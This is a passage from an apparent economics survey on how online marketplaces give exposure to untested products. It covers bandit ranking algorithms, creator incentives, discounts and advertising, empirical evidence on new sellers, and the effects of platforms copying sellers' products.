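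Liu and Ho propose admitting new items by a lottery whose odds fall over time. The item arriving at time t enters with probability M/t, or with certainty if t is less than M, where M is a constant that the platform chooses. Low-quality contributors soon stop posting because they expect too few views to make it worthwhile, while the best item admitted approaches the highest possible quality. In their simulations, with 10,000 arrivals and M set to 10, this lottery did better than admitting a fixed share of entries, for each of four shares between 0.1% and 100%.

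The lottery would be harsh on sellers. With M at 10, the thousandth product to arrive has a 1% chance of admission however good it is, and the platform would admit only about 79 of 10,000 products even if every seller applied. This makes sense if quality never changes and the platform needs only a few excellent products, but much less sense if tastes change and last year's best product may be out of fashion. Liu and Ho suggest a milder version in which the platform first gives every product a small, fixed number of views, then drops those that get poor feedback.

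The flood of new entries may also be smaller for goods than for online content. Liu and Ho's contributors value views for their own sake, whereas a seller earns nothing from viewers who don't buy. Free exposure would still attract products that sell a little and cost almost nothing to list. If a product sells to 2% of viewers and makes $5 per sale, 300 free views bring in $30. That covers the cost of copying a supplier's photograph into a new listing, but almost none of the cost of a prototype, which can be thousands of dollars.

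### Why slow learning discourages effort

*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies creators who make something new in every period and can change their effort each time. The platform recommends one creator to each user, based on the quality of the creators' past work. An effort of e costs a creator eᶜ, where c is at least 1, and each recommendation is worth 1.

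The first algorithm they examine, a version of Hedge, favours creators with a better total record. Its learning rate, η, determines how strongly it reacts to differences in those records. In a small fraction ε of cases, it ignores the records and picks a creator at random. Standard versions reduce the learning rate over time, typically in proportion to 1/√t, because this keeps regret low when creators don't respond to the algorithm.

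When creators do respond, their effort falls towards zero. Suppose a creator skips its effort for one period. It saves eᶜ, and its chance of a recommendation in each later period falls by at most η(1 − ε)e. With a discount factor of γ and a long future, that loss is worth at most η(1 − ε)e × γ/(1 − γ) today. Making the effort is worthwhile only if it costs no more than this, so

e ≤ [η(1 − ε)γ/(1 − γ)]^(1/(c − 1))

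This limit on effort falls as the learning rate falls. If c is 2, γ is 0.9, ε is 0.1 and the learning rate is 1/√t, effort cannot exceed about 0.81 in period 100 and 0.08 in period 10,000. By then, the creator's long record carries so much weight that one more good piece of work hardly changes the creator's position. Hu and colleagues prove a similar limit for an algorithm that observes only the work it recommends. Both results also appear in the version they published in 2026.

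Hu and colleagues find that a faster learning rate, the apparent remedy, can leave the game without a stable outcome in which all creators behave alike. They instead propose a minimum standard, with the platform permanently ceasing to recommend any creator whose work falls below it. With ten creators, a discount factor of 0.9 and c equal to 2, the highest standard that works is just under an effort of 0.3. An effort of 0.3 costs 0.09, which equals the present value of a one-in-ten chance of a recommendation next period. If the standard were higher, creators would rather accept the punishment. Below that limit, all creators meet the standard in every period except the last.

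This standard can't be very high, because each creator must be willing to meet it for a tenth of the audience. Hu and colleagues therefore design another rule that gives creators different standards, so that each can specialize in part of the audience. In the simplest case, with one kind of user, the platform could give the whole audience to a single creator and demand an effort of almost 0.95. Less competition leads to more effort in this case, but newcomers get no audience.

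A permanent ban is much better at encouraging effort than at encouraging testing. In Hu and colleagues' model, creators control the quality of their work exactly, and the platform sees that quality exactly, even for work it doesn't recommend. A seller testing product B lacks that control, since B fails four times out of five even if the seller does everything right. If the platform banned sellers for one failed product, few would test anything like B. Even a milder rule that ranks sellers by their overall record would make a failed test more harmful to the seller by reducing the exposure of everything else they offer. Ranking each product on its own record avoids this.

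### Faking the signal

A ranking algorithm responds to evidence of quality, and sellers can sometimes produce that evidence more easily than they can improve the product. One way is to raise the price on another channel. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) studies another, in which sellers misreport a product's features, for instance by changing its description so that the algorithm scores it as more relevant than it is. If each seller does what is best for itself, algorithms that ignore this incentive have linear regret, which means the average loss per viewer doesn't shrink as the platform collects more data.

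Buening et al., in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, find that such algorithms also generally fail when contributors can manipulate their click rates. Their alternative, UCB-S, adds a threat against options that appear to do this, and they show that it keeps regret low in every equilibrium.

The effect of a fake purchase depends on the ranking rule. In the earlier example of an upper-confidence-bound ranking, a product that nobody wants gets about 97 views before it falls behind. With 20 fake purchases, it gets about 177, or four extra views per fake purchase. The effect wears off because each real viewer who doesn't buy lowers the product's average. Under a one-off sales target, however, a single fake purchase can decide whether the product keeps its place permanently.

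### Three incentives that can conflict

Exposure can encourage a seller to supply something new, to make it good, or to fake its results. Changing how much exposure newcomers receive can strengthen one of these incentives and weaken another.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 visitors to divide between two new products, one from a seller and one from a rival. It first shows each product to the same guaranteed number of visitors, then gives all the remaining visitors to the product that has sold more, or splits them evenly if there is a tie. The rival's product sells to 5% of its visitors. The table shows how many views the seller can expect from a weak product that sells to only 2%. It also shows how many expected views the seller gains by raising an ordinary product's sales rate from 5% to 8%, and how many it gains by adding one fake sale to an ordinary product.

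| Guaranteed visitors per product | Total views for a weak product | Extra views from improving the product | Extra views from one fake sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 305 | 153 | 229 |
| 100 | 198 | 244 | 102 |
| 400 | 402 | 92 | 13 |

With a guarantee of 25 early views, the outcome is mostly luck, so weak products often win and one fake sale helps a seller more than a real improvement does. Raising the guarantee to 100 helps in every respect, because the better product wins more often and 800 visitors still remain for the winner. In this range, guaranteed early views encourage investment in quality, as in Nguyen's model of online creators.

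When the guarantee rises from 100 to 400, the better product wins 96% of the time, but winning brings only 200 extra visitors, so the seller has less reason to improve it. A weak product gets twice as many views as before, which gives the seller more reason to list weak products. The incentive to cheat almost disappears. A platform whose main problem is fake sales would therefore choose a larger guarantee than one whose main problem is poor quality.

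The same conflict appears in Hu and colleagues' formula, where more frequent random recommendations lower the limit on creators' effort. If ε rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and c is 2, the limit falls by 44%. Random exposure gives newcomers a chance to be seen, but it gives the same chance to creators who have made no effort.

The timing of exposure, before or after the result, matters to a seller whose test is expensive and risky. A guarantee of exposure helps the seller find out whether the product works, but does little to repay the cost of the test if the reward for success is small. A larger guarantee gives the seller better information about its product but can reduce its income from it. If the 1,000 visitors are all the demand there will ever be, a seller whose product sells to 8% of them can expect 744 views with a guarantee of 100 and 592 with a guarantee of 400.

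## How much exposure a platform gives untested products, and who pays for it

Most of the visitors a platform guarantees to a new product would probably have done better with an established one. If the platform simply sends them to the new product, they bear the loss from testing it. The seller can take on some of that loss by discounting the product or advertising it, but has reason to only if it expects to earn the money back.

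### Why buyers wait for someone else

Suppose an established bicycle trailer and a new one both sell for $50. Every buyer values the established trailer at $60, so each gains $10 by buying it. The new trailer has a 0.3 probability of being good. It is worth $66 if it is good and $54 if it isn't. Its average value is $57.60, so the first person to try it gives up an average of $2.40 compared with buying the established trailer.

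Later buyers can read that person's review and choose the better trailer. If the new one is good, each of them gains $6, so the expected gain before the test is $1.80 per later buyer. The test is worthwhile if at least two people buy later, and far more so if thousands do, but no single buyer has a reason to go first.

A platform can avoid this problem by ranking the new trailer first. In the model from *The importance of exploration in online marketplaces*, pure exploration often gives the best possible rate of successful matches because of network effects between buyers and sellers.

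### Discounts and advertising as payment for trials

The seller can persuade the first buyer by cutting the price to $47.60. If supplying a trailer costs $50, the seller loses $2.40 on that sale. But if the trailer proves good, the seller can charge later buyers up to $56, since the established trailer still costs them $50. Allowing for the chance that the trailer is bad, the seller expects to earn $1.80 from each later buyer, so it will pay for the test if there are at least two of them. Two is also the minimum number of later buyers that makes the test worthwhile for buyers and sellers taken together.

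But if rivals list the same trailer as soon as the reviews appear, the price falls back to $50 and the seller cannot recover its discount.

A commission discourages spending on discounts less than it discourages spending on development. Suppose the platform takes 10% and a trailer costs $45 to supply, so that the break-even price is still $50. Of the $2.40 discount, the seller bears $2.16 and the platform bears 24 cents in lost commission. The platform therefore bears 10% of the discount, the same share it takes of the later income, but it pays nothing towards a prototype.

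When a seller advertises, the money goes to the platform instead of compensating the buyer who takes the risk. On the Chinese marketplace that Jin and Sun studied, winning bidders' products appear in sponsored positions regardless of their normal rank.

Advertising can help buyers find good new products if sellers know which of their products are good. Suppose two sellers each earn $5 per sale. A click is worth 40 cents to the seller of a new product that 8% of visitors buy, and 25 cents to the seller of an established product that 5% of visitors buy. If the first seller knows its product is better, it can outbid the second.

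A seller testing a product doesn't know whether it will sell. If the product has a 20% chance of selling to 8% of visitors and otherwise sells to nobody, and each sale brings in $5, a click brings in 8 cents on average. At 25 cents a click, 100 clicks cost $25 and bring in $8, so advertising adds $17 to the cost of the test. On average, one test in five succeeds, so each success has to earn another $85 after the test to cover the advertising.

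New sellers face other disadvantages. Jin and Sun cite research showing that established sellers advertise far more than new ones and sometimes get better returns. They also note that a platform that depends on advertising revenue may charge a new seller more for a trial than the trial is worth.

### When price competition leads to too much testing

A buyer who purchases repeatedly, such as a café buying coffee beans, can use what it learns from trying a product in later purchases. *Learning and Strategic Pricing* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 1996) studies one such buyer, who chooses among competing sellers without knowing at first what each product is worth. If prices were fixed, the buyer would face an ordinary bandit problem. When sellers compete on price, they can share the costs and benefits of learning with the buyer over time through the prices they set.

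Bergemann and Välimäki prove that the amount of testing is then efficient in every Markov perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which each choice depends only on what everyone currently believes about the products. Sellers sometimes charge less than cost to keep the buyer experimenting. Kehoe, Larsen and Pastorino (2017) describe the pricing rule behind this result in *Dynamic Competition in the Era of Big Data*. The seller who makes the sale charges a margin equal to its product's current worth to the buyer minus that of its rival's product. For the new trailer, that margin is $57.60 minus $60, so it sells for $2.40 below its break-even price.

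In *Experimentation in Markets*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2000) examine a new product whose performance everyone can see, so buyers can learn from one another's purchases. They find that when sellers set prices strategically, there is too much testing if the product has a single market. If the seller launches it in many separate markets, sales approach the efficient path as the number of markets grows. According to Kehoe and colleagues, Bolton and Harris found that free-riding leads to too little testing in a similar game without prices.

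A two-period example, much simpler than Bergemann and Välimäki's model, shows how an untested product can get too much exposure. One seller now sells the established trailer and another sells the new one. One person buys in the first period and another in the second. In the second period, the seller with the better trailer charges the highest price that still beats a rival selling at $50. The second-period outcomes are as follows.

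| Later period | If nobody tested the new trailer | If somebody did (average) |
|---|---|---|
| New seller's profit | $0 | $1.80 |
| Established seller's profit | $2.40 | $4.20 |
| Buyer's benefit | $7.60 | $5.80 |
| Total | $10.00 | $11.80 |

Both sellers, including the established one, gain from the test. Before the test, the two trailers are worth similar amounts on average, so their sellers compete closely. Afterwards one trailer is clearly better, so its seller can charge $56. The later buyer loses $1.80 on average from the higher prices.

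The test adds $1.80 to the total in the later period but costs $2.40 now, so it isn't worthwhile. It happens anyway if the two buyers are different people. The new seller will go as low as $48.20 to win the first sale, while the established seller would rather let the test go ahead than charge less than $51.80. At those prices, the first buyer gains $9.40 from buying the new trailer and only $8.20 from buying the established one, so the new seller wins the sale.

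A buyer who buys in both periods also counts the $1.80 that the test will cost them later. The established trailer is then the better choice over the two periods, at $15.80 against $15.20, so the wasteful test doesn't happen. A one-time buyer ignores the effect on the next buyer's prices.

In this example, the excess affects only tests of marginal value, because the test is worthwhile anyway if there are two or more later buyers. The excess disappears if several sellers offer the established trailer, because none of them then profits when the new one fails.

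Kehoe and colleagues show that the result for a single returning buyer can also fail. If each seller offers several products, and some reveal more than others about whether the buyer likes the brand, sellers may provide too little information or too much. Testing can also be inefficient when there are three sellers with one product each. The weakest seller might gain if the second-best made the next sale, but it has no way to pay the best seller to give up that sale.

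In their model, the outcome is efficient again if competition is intense enough, for instance if at least two sellers offer every product. But the products in that model already exist. A seller who expects a rival to offer an identical trailer from the first day expects no profit from it and has no reason to develop it.

### One price for everyone

Most marketplace sellers charge the same price to a buyer who already loves the product and to one who has never tried it. Weng (2015), in *Dynamic pricing in the presence of individual learning*, analyses a monopolist who does this with a product that suits some people and not others. Buyers can learn whether it suits them only by trying it themselves, though everyone can see the results. As long as no one has a good experience, buyers become more pessimistic, and the seller must keep cutting the price to keep them trying the product.

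Once one buyer discovers that the product works, the seller has a reason to raise the price, even though buyers who are still unsure will then not try it. Suppose the first buyer would now pay $30 for a skin cream, while a second, who is still unsure, would pay $12. The seller can sell to both at $12 and take in $24, or sell only to the first at $30. It will keep the price low only if the chance of winning over the second buyer is worth more than the $6 it gives up. Weng proves that the seller always stops the trials too early once at least one buyer is known to like the product.

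The problem doesn't arise when buyers learn about a product through bad news, such as side effects from a medicine. A buyer who has a bad reaction leaves, so everyone still buying has the same opinion of the product and a single price suits them all.

A seller could avoid the conflict by offering a discount only to first-time buyers. Kehoe and colleagues estimated the effects of fully personalised prices using eBay purchases of Apple and Samsung phones and tablets by more than 764,100 buyers between 2014 and 2017. Most buyers would gain, and by more than the sellers would lose, but buyers already sure which brand they liked would pay more. These estimates come from a simulation involving two of the world's best-known brands, so they provide little evidence about unknown sellers.

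### What a platform that lives on commissions wants

Sellers already create some exploration when they discount their new products, and the platform must decide whether to change that amount by steering buyers. In Hagiu and Wright's theory, the platform may want more exploration than sellers create, less, or the same amount. The trailers can illustrate each possibility, although the reasons given here do not come from Hagiu and Wright's model.

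In one case, several sellers offer the established trailer at $50, only one has the new trailer, and the commission is 10%. Selling the new trailer at a discount costs the platform 24 cents in commission on the first sale and brings in an extra 18 cents on average from each later buyer. The seller loses $2.16 on the first sale and gains an average of $1.62 from each later buyer. Both amounts are nine times the platform's, so the test becomes profitable for both at the second later buyer, and the platform has no reason to steer anyone.

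Now suppose a success would prompt other sellers to offer similar trailers, and these would attract people who had never thought of buying one. The platform would collect about $5 on every additional sale, whoever made it, but the seller who ran the test would earn nothing from its rivals' sales. The platform would therefore want more exploration than the seller is willing to pay for.

A cheaper product can have the opposite effect. If a new trailer costs $25 to supply and sells for $35, its seller makes $6.50 per sale after commission, and its buyers may be delighted. But the platform makes only $3.50 per sale, compared with $5 for the established trailer. Unless the lower price brings in enough additional buyers, a platform that cares only about commissions would rather steer people to the established trailer.

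A platform may also divert buyers away from a seller who is unsure about demand, to keep that seller from learning about it. *Information Disclosure and Promotion Policy Design for Platforms* (2019) finds this for platforms that use promotion to encourage low prices.

### Experimenting first and showing proven products later

*Dual Learning* (Janssen and Mauring, 2025) models a platform that aims only to end up with the best possible product at the top of its ranking. Buyers arrive one at a time and can inspect as many products as they like before choosing one. Inspecting a product takes some effort, s, and reveals what it is worth to that buyer. The platform sees what buyers inspect and buy, but not how much they like it.

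In the simplest version, all buyers agree on what each product is worth, and that value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A buyer who sees products in random order takes the first one worth at least 1 − √(2s), where s is the cost of inspecting one more product. If s is 0.05, this threshold is 0.68. A platform that always gives the current buyer the best ranking it can will show that product first to every later buyer. They will all buy it, so the platform never finds out whether it has anything better.

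The platform can learn more if it hides what it knows for a while:

1. It shows an early group of buyers products in random order and records what they buy.
2. It shows the next group those purchases at the top of the ranking, giving each product a turn in first place. These buyers know that the next product on the list has also satisfied somebody, so they become pickier and reject some products that the early group accepted.
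3. It drops the rejected products and repeats the process with new groups. If fewer than two products survive, it starts again.

Eventually the product in first place is worth at least 1 − 2s, or 0.90 in the example. The platform can't raise this minimum further, because every buyer accepts a product that good without looking at another. If products are harder to inspect, buyers stop looking sooner and the platform learns less.

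Early buyers bear the loss from experimentation. Janssen and Mauring's formulas imply that a buyer who sees a random ranking gets an average payoff of 0.68 after inspection costs. If the platform instead put the first buyer's purchase on top, the second and all later buyers would get 0.79. With experimentation, later buyers get 0.90. Each early buyer who misses out on the better ranking therefore loses about 0.11, and each later buyer gains about the same amount.

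When buyers' tastes differ more, buyers do more of the searching themselves. Once tastes differ beyond a certain level, the platform can find a product whose general appeal is as close to the maximum as it likes, and it must then decide when to replace the top-ranked product.

Competition between platforms makes experiments harder to run, because buyers would rather use a platform that isn't experimenting on them. Janssen and Mauring find that if buyers don't know how many people use each platform, competing platforms don't experiment and so learn less than a monopolist would. If buyers do know, they prefer the largest platform for its better recommendations, even if it experiments a little, so it can learn as much in the long run as a monopolist. A newcomer with a more convenient website may fail to attract buyers because the older platform has already done its experiments.

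In the model, sellers make no decisions and all products are available from the start. If a marketplace followed the policy exactly, a trailer listed after the experiments ended would get no visitors, so nobody would pay to develop one. A platform that wants sellers to keep creating products therefore has to keep reserving some exposure for new ones, even after it has found products that satisfy everyone.

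### New sellers on a large Chinese marketplace

Jin and Sun had administrative records showing how much exposure one real platform gave newcomers. The table follows every 10,000 sellers who completed registration in a given year. Sellers meet the small-business threshold if their monthly revenue is in the top tenth of all sellers.

| Per 10,000 registered sellers | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
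| Had any visitors within a year | 3,246 | 4,536 | 5,069 |
| Averaged more than 100 visitors a month | 2,791 | 3,001 | 2,280 |
| Earned any revenue within a year | 1,940 | 2,953 | 1,525 |
| Reached the small-business threshold in the first month | 87 | 125 | 62 |
| Were above it in the twelfth month | 59 | 55 | 43 |

The platform spread its visitors more thinly over time. Among new sellers who had any visitors, the share averaging more than 100 a month fell from 86% in 2015 to 45% in 2019. With few visitors, a seller may not be able to tell whether a product has failed. If 4% of the people who see a product buy it, there is a 13% chance that none of the first 50 visitors will.

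The reason so few sellers succeeded in 2019 is less clear. Registrations rose by a third that year, which may have brought in less serious sellers. For sellers who joined late in 2019, their first year also included the start of the pandemic.

To find out whether newcomers deserved more exposure, Jin and Sun looked at what buyers did after clicking on them. They used search records from May to August 2019 and grouped the products that one buyer clicked on while searching for the same keywords on the same day. They kept only groups with at least three products, because many of the smaller ones did not come from genuine shopping. This left 6.0 million groups, called search sessions here, with an average of 4.6 sellers each.

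New sellers appeared in fewer than 0.1% of all sessions in the platform's records, so Jin and Sun oversampled buyers who had visited one. To compare purchase rates, they used about 1.1 million sessions in which the buyer had clicked on both new and established sellers and was in effect choosing between the two. Their other comparisons are between sessions that were alike in keywords, date and number of products viewed, and also adjust for differences between individual buyers.

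| | Average for established sellers | Difference for new sellers | Difference after adjusting for seller characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer purchases from the seller after clicking | 17% | +1.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Buyer asks for a return or refund | 7.8% | −0.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Buyer purchases from the seller again | 6.4% | +0.6 points | +0.4 points |
| Session ends in a purchase, for each additional new seller | 4.1% | +0.3 points | +0.2 points |

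Jin and Sun reason that a platform exploring heavily would often show new sellers it expected to be worse than established ones, and that buyers who clicked on newcomers would then buy less often. In fact, those buyers bought slightly more often and were slightly happier afterwards, so Jin and Sun conclude that the platform gave newcomers too little exposure.

The bottom row is the most direct evidence for this because it measures whether newcomers add purchases or take them from other sellers. Jin and Sun's introduction describes the effect as a 3% increase in the likelihood of a purchase, but the coefficient in their table is 0.003, an increase of 0.3 percentage points, or about 7% of the 4.1% average.

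That average is uncertain, because a summary of the same 6.0 million sessions lists 18% as ending in a purchase. Two regressions on very different samples also have the same R² (a measure of how well a regression fits the data). Both look like drafting errors in a working paper, and they make the sizes of the effects less reliable than their signs.

### Why good results after a click may mislead

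The bigger difficulty is that Jin and Sun observed which products buyers clicked on, but not which ones the platform showed them. Suppose the platform shows an established product and a new one to 1,000 people each. The established product gets 100 clicks and 17 sales. Buyers are wary of the new one and click only if it looks like exactly what they want, so it gets 20 clicks and 4 sales. The new product has more sales per click (20% against 17%), but less than a quarter as many sales overall. A platform that gave it more exposure would lose money in the short run.

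Jin and Sun acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the platform may have ranked newcomers highly but buyers skipped them because they had no reviews. They therefore treat their results as a measure of how little exploration takes place, without trying to separate the platform's choices from those of buyers. If buyers are the cause, a discount that gets people to try a new product would help it more than a higher rank alone.

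Adjusting for seller characteristics also shrinks the gap in purchase rates by about three-quarters, so most of the gap reflects differences that Jin and Sun could observe. Price may be one of them. If newcomers were discounting to attract their first customers, buyers may have chosen them for their lower prices, and the higher purchase rate would not show that their products were better.

The data also cover new sellers rather than untested products. A new seller may list a phone case that hundreds of others already sell, while an established seller may launch something nobody has seen before. The established seller's reviews and reputation can reassure buyers, so its untested product may get a different amount of exposure than a newcomer's products do.

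### What happened when new sellers got more visitors

An experiment that Jin and Sun ran on the same marketplace comes closer to showing cause and effect. Between May 2019 and June 2020, they offered free online training to more than two million new sellers, chosen at random from everyone who registered. Only 13.9% took up any of the training tasks in their first month.

The training made sellers 2.3% more likely to advertise. Over the first three months, their traffic from advertising rose by 7.6%, their total traffic by 1.3% and their revenue by 1.7%. These changes are small, and only 7% of new sellers advertised in their first year. If the 2.3% is relative to that 7%, the training created fewer than two additional advertisers per thousand sellers.

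Jin and Sun then repeated their comparisons for trained and untrained newcomers. If the platform had been overlooking good sellers, a little more advertising should have brought visitors to some newcomers who were slightly weaker than those already getting them, but still better than the average established seller. The results weakly support this. Trained sellers' purchase rate after a click was 0.16 points lower, a difference that is small compared with the newcomers' 1.3-point lead and could easily be due to chance. Their returns were 0.54 points higher, the only statistically significant difference in the main comparisons.

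Jin and Sun found that the training modestly increased sellers' visitors and revenue but had no effect on the variety of products they offered. They mention the second result only briefly, but they measured it precisely, and it is the most relevant to the incentive to test new products. However, the sellers had to pay for the additional visitors, and the increase was tiny. A seller who could count on 100 free visitors for every new listing might respond quite differently.

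In other experiments, researchers gave new suppliers a much stronger push by placing orders with them on service and e-commerce platforms (Pallais 2014 and Bai and colleagues 2020, cited by Jin and Sun). The chosen suppliers grew faster afterwards and were more likely to survive. This is good evidence that a first customer helps a newcomer who has already joined. But the suppliers did not know the orders were coming, so the results don't measure whether expecting exposure leads sellers to test more products. To measure that, a platform would have to announce guaranteed exposure for some sellers and not others, then count how many new products each group developed.

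## How the prospect of being copied changes what a seller tests

A seller's earnings from a successful product depend on how much exposure the product gets and how long it sells before the platform copies it. A seller that expects to be copied has less reason to pay for an expensive test. In Seo and colleagues' model, though, such a seller sometimes tests more products than one that is safe from copying, because it has to look for a new product each time the platform copies a successful one.

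### The countdown

Each product in the model is in one of four states. It starts undeveloped, and a test reveals whether it is good (high demand) or bad (low demand). A good product starts a countdown of T periods, counting the test period as the first. When the countdown ends, the platform launches its own version and the product moves to the fourth state, "entered", in which the platform takes all the income.

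To put the delay into the Gittins index, let m be the number of periods for which the seller has a good product to itself, with later periods counting for less:

m = 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T) ÷ (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, m is 1 for a delay of one period, 3.44 for four, 5.70 for eight and 8.15 for 16. If the platform never copied the product, m would be 10, so the seller loses almost a fifth of the value of a success even with a delay of 16 periods.

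The two formulas for the index are the same as before, except that m replaces 1/(1 − γ) wherever the product is good:

Keep a dud: [−c + pHm + (1 − p)L/(1 − γ)] ÷ [pm + (1 − p)/(1 − γ)]

Drop a dud: [−c + pHm + (1 − p)L] ÷ [pm + (1 − p)]

As before, c is the cost of the test, p is the chance of high demand, H and L are the high and low incomes, and the index is the larger of the two ratios unless both are negative.

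With a delay of eight periods, the risky product B has an expected net income of −120 + 0.2 × 200 × 5.70, or about 108. Its expected discounted time is 0.2 × 5.70 + 0.8, or about 1.94. Its index is therefore 108 / 1.94, or about 55.6, compared with 100 without copying. The index falls because the seller has fewer good periods in which to recover the 120. Time after the platform's entry doesn't count against B, because the seller can then sell something else.

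### Why the seller can still follow the index

Copying breaks one of the conditions behind the index rule, that a product stays the same while the seller offers something else. Suppose the delay before a product is copied is four periods, and the seller has just found that product A is good. If the seller spends the next two periods selling B, the time left before A is copied falls from three periods to one.

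Seo and colleagues prove that the index rule is still optimal. They compare the real marketplace with an imaginary one in which a product's countdown pauses whenever the seller offers something else. Products in the imaginary marketplace are independent, so the index rule is the best strategy there. Any strategy also earns the seller at least as much there as in the real marketplace, because a pause can only give the seller more time with a good product. Therefore, no strategy in the real marketplace can earn more than the index rule earns in the imaginary one.

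The index rule reaches that limit because a seller who follows it never uses the pause. The seller tests a product only when it has the highest index. If the product turns out to be good, its index rises to H, its full income per period, while the other products' indices don't change. The seller therefore keeps selling the good product until the platform copies it. The countdown runs the same way in both marketplaces, so the seller earns the same in both, and no other strategy can earn more.

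This argument holds only if the other products' indices don't change during the countdown. They might change if rival sellers are running their own tests, and Seo and colleagues don't use the index to solve the version of their model with several sellers.

### Four responses to the delay

The table shows how a seller with one product of each type responds to different delays. The last column is the seller's expected income after testing costs, in today's money.

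| Copying delay T | Index of A | Index of B | What the seller does | Expected number of products tested | Value to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | Not worth testing | Tests only A | 1 | 250 |
| 4 | 66.2 | 11.8 | Tests A, and tests B only after the platform copies a good A | 1.5 | 378 |
| 8 | 77.6 | 55.6 | Tests A, then B, either at once if A is bad or after the platform copies a good A | 2 | 513 |
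| 16 | 83.6 | 84.7 | Tests B, then A, either at once if B is bad or after the platform copies a good B | 2 | 666 |
| No copying | 86.4 | 100 | Tests B, then A if B is bad | 1.8 | 784 |

B is worth testing only if the expected revenue of 40m is more than the cost of 120, so m must be greater than 3. It reaches 3 at a delay of about 3.4 periods. With a shorter delay, the seller tests only A. If A is good, the seller sells it until the platform copies it and then has nothing left worth selling.

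With a delay between 3.4 and 7.2, testing B is worthwhile, but less profitable than continuing to sell a disappointing A, which brings in 50 per period and is safe from copying. A seller whose A disappoints therefore keeps selling it and never tests B. The seller tests B only if A succeeds and the platform then copies it.

B's index reaches 50 at a delay of about 7.2. At longer delays, the seller drops A if it disappoints and tests B immediately. At a delay of about 15.3, where m is 8, B's index overtakes A's and the seller tests B first, as it would without copying. Since T is a whole number, the four ranges are 1 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, and 16 or more.

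Whether these delays are long depends on the length of a period. A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to an interest rate of about 11% per period. If the discount factor reflects only interest, a period is closer to a year than a month, and few consumer products sell steadily for 16 years. If it also reflects a good chance that the product will go out of fashion in any given period, a period could be a month or two.

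The seller switches to testing A before B when copying takes 20% of the value of a success, but a commission has to take about 29% of revenue to cause the same switch. Copying has the stronger effect because it reduces only the income from successes, which is all of B's income. A also earns something when it disappoints, and a commission takes part of that income while copying does not.

If the platform copies good products after five periods or fewer, the seller would prefer A to be bad. With a delay of four periods, for example, a good A is worth 344 to the seller, plus about 12 for the chance to test B afterwards, while a bad A is worth 500. The seller can't act on this preference in the model, because the platform always sees the true demand. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) cites a model of Amazon by Jiang, Jerath and Srinivasan in which sellers may hide strong demand to keep the platform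 out.

### More tests, but not the same tests

With a copying delay of eight periods or more, the seller tests both products. Without copying, it tests 1.8 on average, because in the one case in five where B succeeds, it keeps B forever and never tests A. Copying forces it to move on to A even then. The seller is worse off with copying at every delay, so the extra test doesn't mean the marketplace is more rewarding for it.

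The count also weights all tests equally, whenever they happen. Whether copying increases testing in this example depends partly on how heavily later tests are discounted. Without copying, the seller always tests B in the first period. With a delay of eight, it tests B in the second period if A is bad and in the ninth if A is good. If each test is discounted at the seller's factor of 0.9, the total is 1.67 with a delay of eight and 1.72 without copying, so copying reduces testing slightly. At the platform's factor of 0.95, the total is 1.81 with the delay and 1.76 without copying, so copying increases testing.

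A platform or regulator that measured innovation by counting new products could also record an improvement when a seller drops its risky product. Seo and colleagues consider a seller with three products like A and one like B. Without copying, the seller starts with B, the risky product, and tests 2.38 products on average. When the copying delay is three periods, B isn't worth testing, and the seller tests the three safe products instead.

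### If sellers can offer several products or keep some customers

The increase in testing depends on the seller being able to offer only one product at a time. If it could sell A and B together, it would test both with no copying, only A if copying were delayed by up to three periods, and both if the delay were four periods or more. Copying could then reduce testing but never increase it.

Many small developers seem to concentrate on one product. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, found that developers in their sample of Android apps had 1.2 apps on average, and that 85% worked in a single category. But this doesn't show that a successful app kept them from making another. A developer may have only one app because it had only one good idea, and losing the app wouldn't give it another.

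The result also depends on the platform taking all of the seller's income from a product once it enters. If the seller kept a large enough fraction of that income, it would stay with a successful B, and the expected number of tests would fall back to 1.8. By the same index calculation, that fraction is about 42% with a delay of 16 periods and about 64% with a delay of eight. If the seller kept 95%, it would test the same products in the same order as without copying, even if the platform copied every success after a single period.

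### How developers reacted to the threat of entry

Measuring the effect of a threat is difficult because researchers can usually see when a platform enters a market but not when sellers began to expect it. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, addressed this problem by using the rivalry between Apple and Google. They identified 31 occasions between 2007 and 2015 when Apple competed directly with outside developers by releasing its own app or an important feature. Google entered the same area in 84% of these cases, usually after Apple. An Android developer who saw Apple release a flashlight tool therefore had good reason to expect one from Google.

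Wen and Zhu studied Android apps in three areas that Apple had entered and Google had not: flashlights, podcasts and Guided Access, a feature that restricts a device to a single app. They compared changes in these apps with changes in apps by unaffected developers in the same category. Developers under threat reduced innovation on the exposed apps by 5.1% and raised those apps' prices by 1.8%, which suggests that they were trying to earn what they could before any entry by Google.

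When Google's entry was imminent, developers also shifted effort to their other apps, updating them 4% more and introducing 3% to 10% more new ones. But developers whose exposed apps were popular increased innovation on those apps by 7.8% and on unaffected ones by 15%. Wen and Zhu suggest that a developer with many users may want to be a strong competitor if Google stays out, or an attractive company to buy if it enters.

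The increase in new apps is the closest of these results to a measure of seller testing, and it agrees with the idea that copying pushes sellers towards new products. But in Seo and colleagues' model, a seller with a good product tests another only after the platform's version arrives, whereas the Android developers turned to new apps before then. They could do this because a developer can keep selling a finished app while writing the next one. The model rules this out by limiting each seller to one product at a time.

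The developers could also switch to safer products, whereas in the model the same delay applies to every product. They were already in business when the threat appeared, so someone who thought of making a podcast app, saw what Apple had done and took a job instead would not be counted as a developer who reduced innovation. Wen and Zhu add that many apps already had similar features, so some of the work developers gave up may have been wasteful.

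### When the platform's product attracts customers

Foerderer and colleagues studied Google's entry into the photography app market, which developers probably did not expect. Google released its Photos app on 28 May 2015 without advance notice, and it had rarely entered its developers' markets before. In the 2016 version of the study, the researchers compared 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps over the three months before and after the release. To measure innovation, they searched each update's notes for words indicating new features and counted updates with such words as major.

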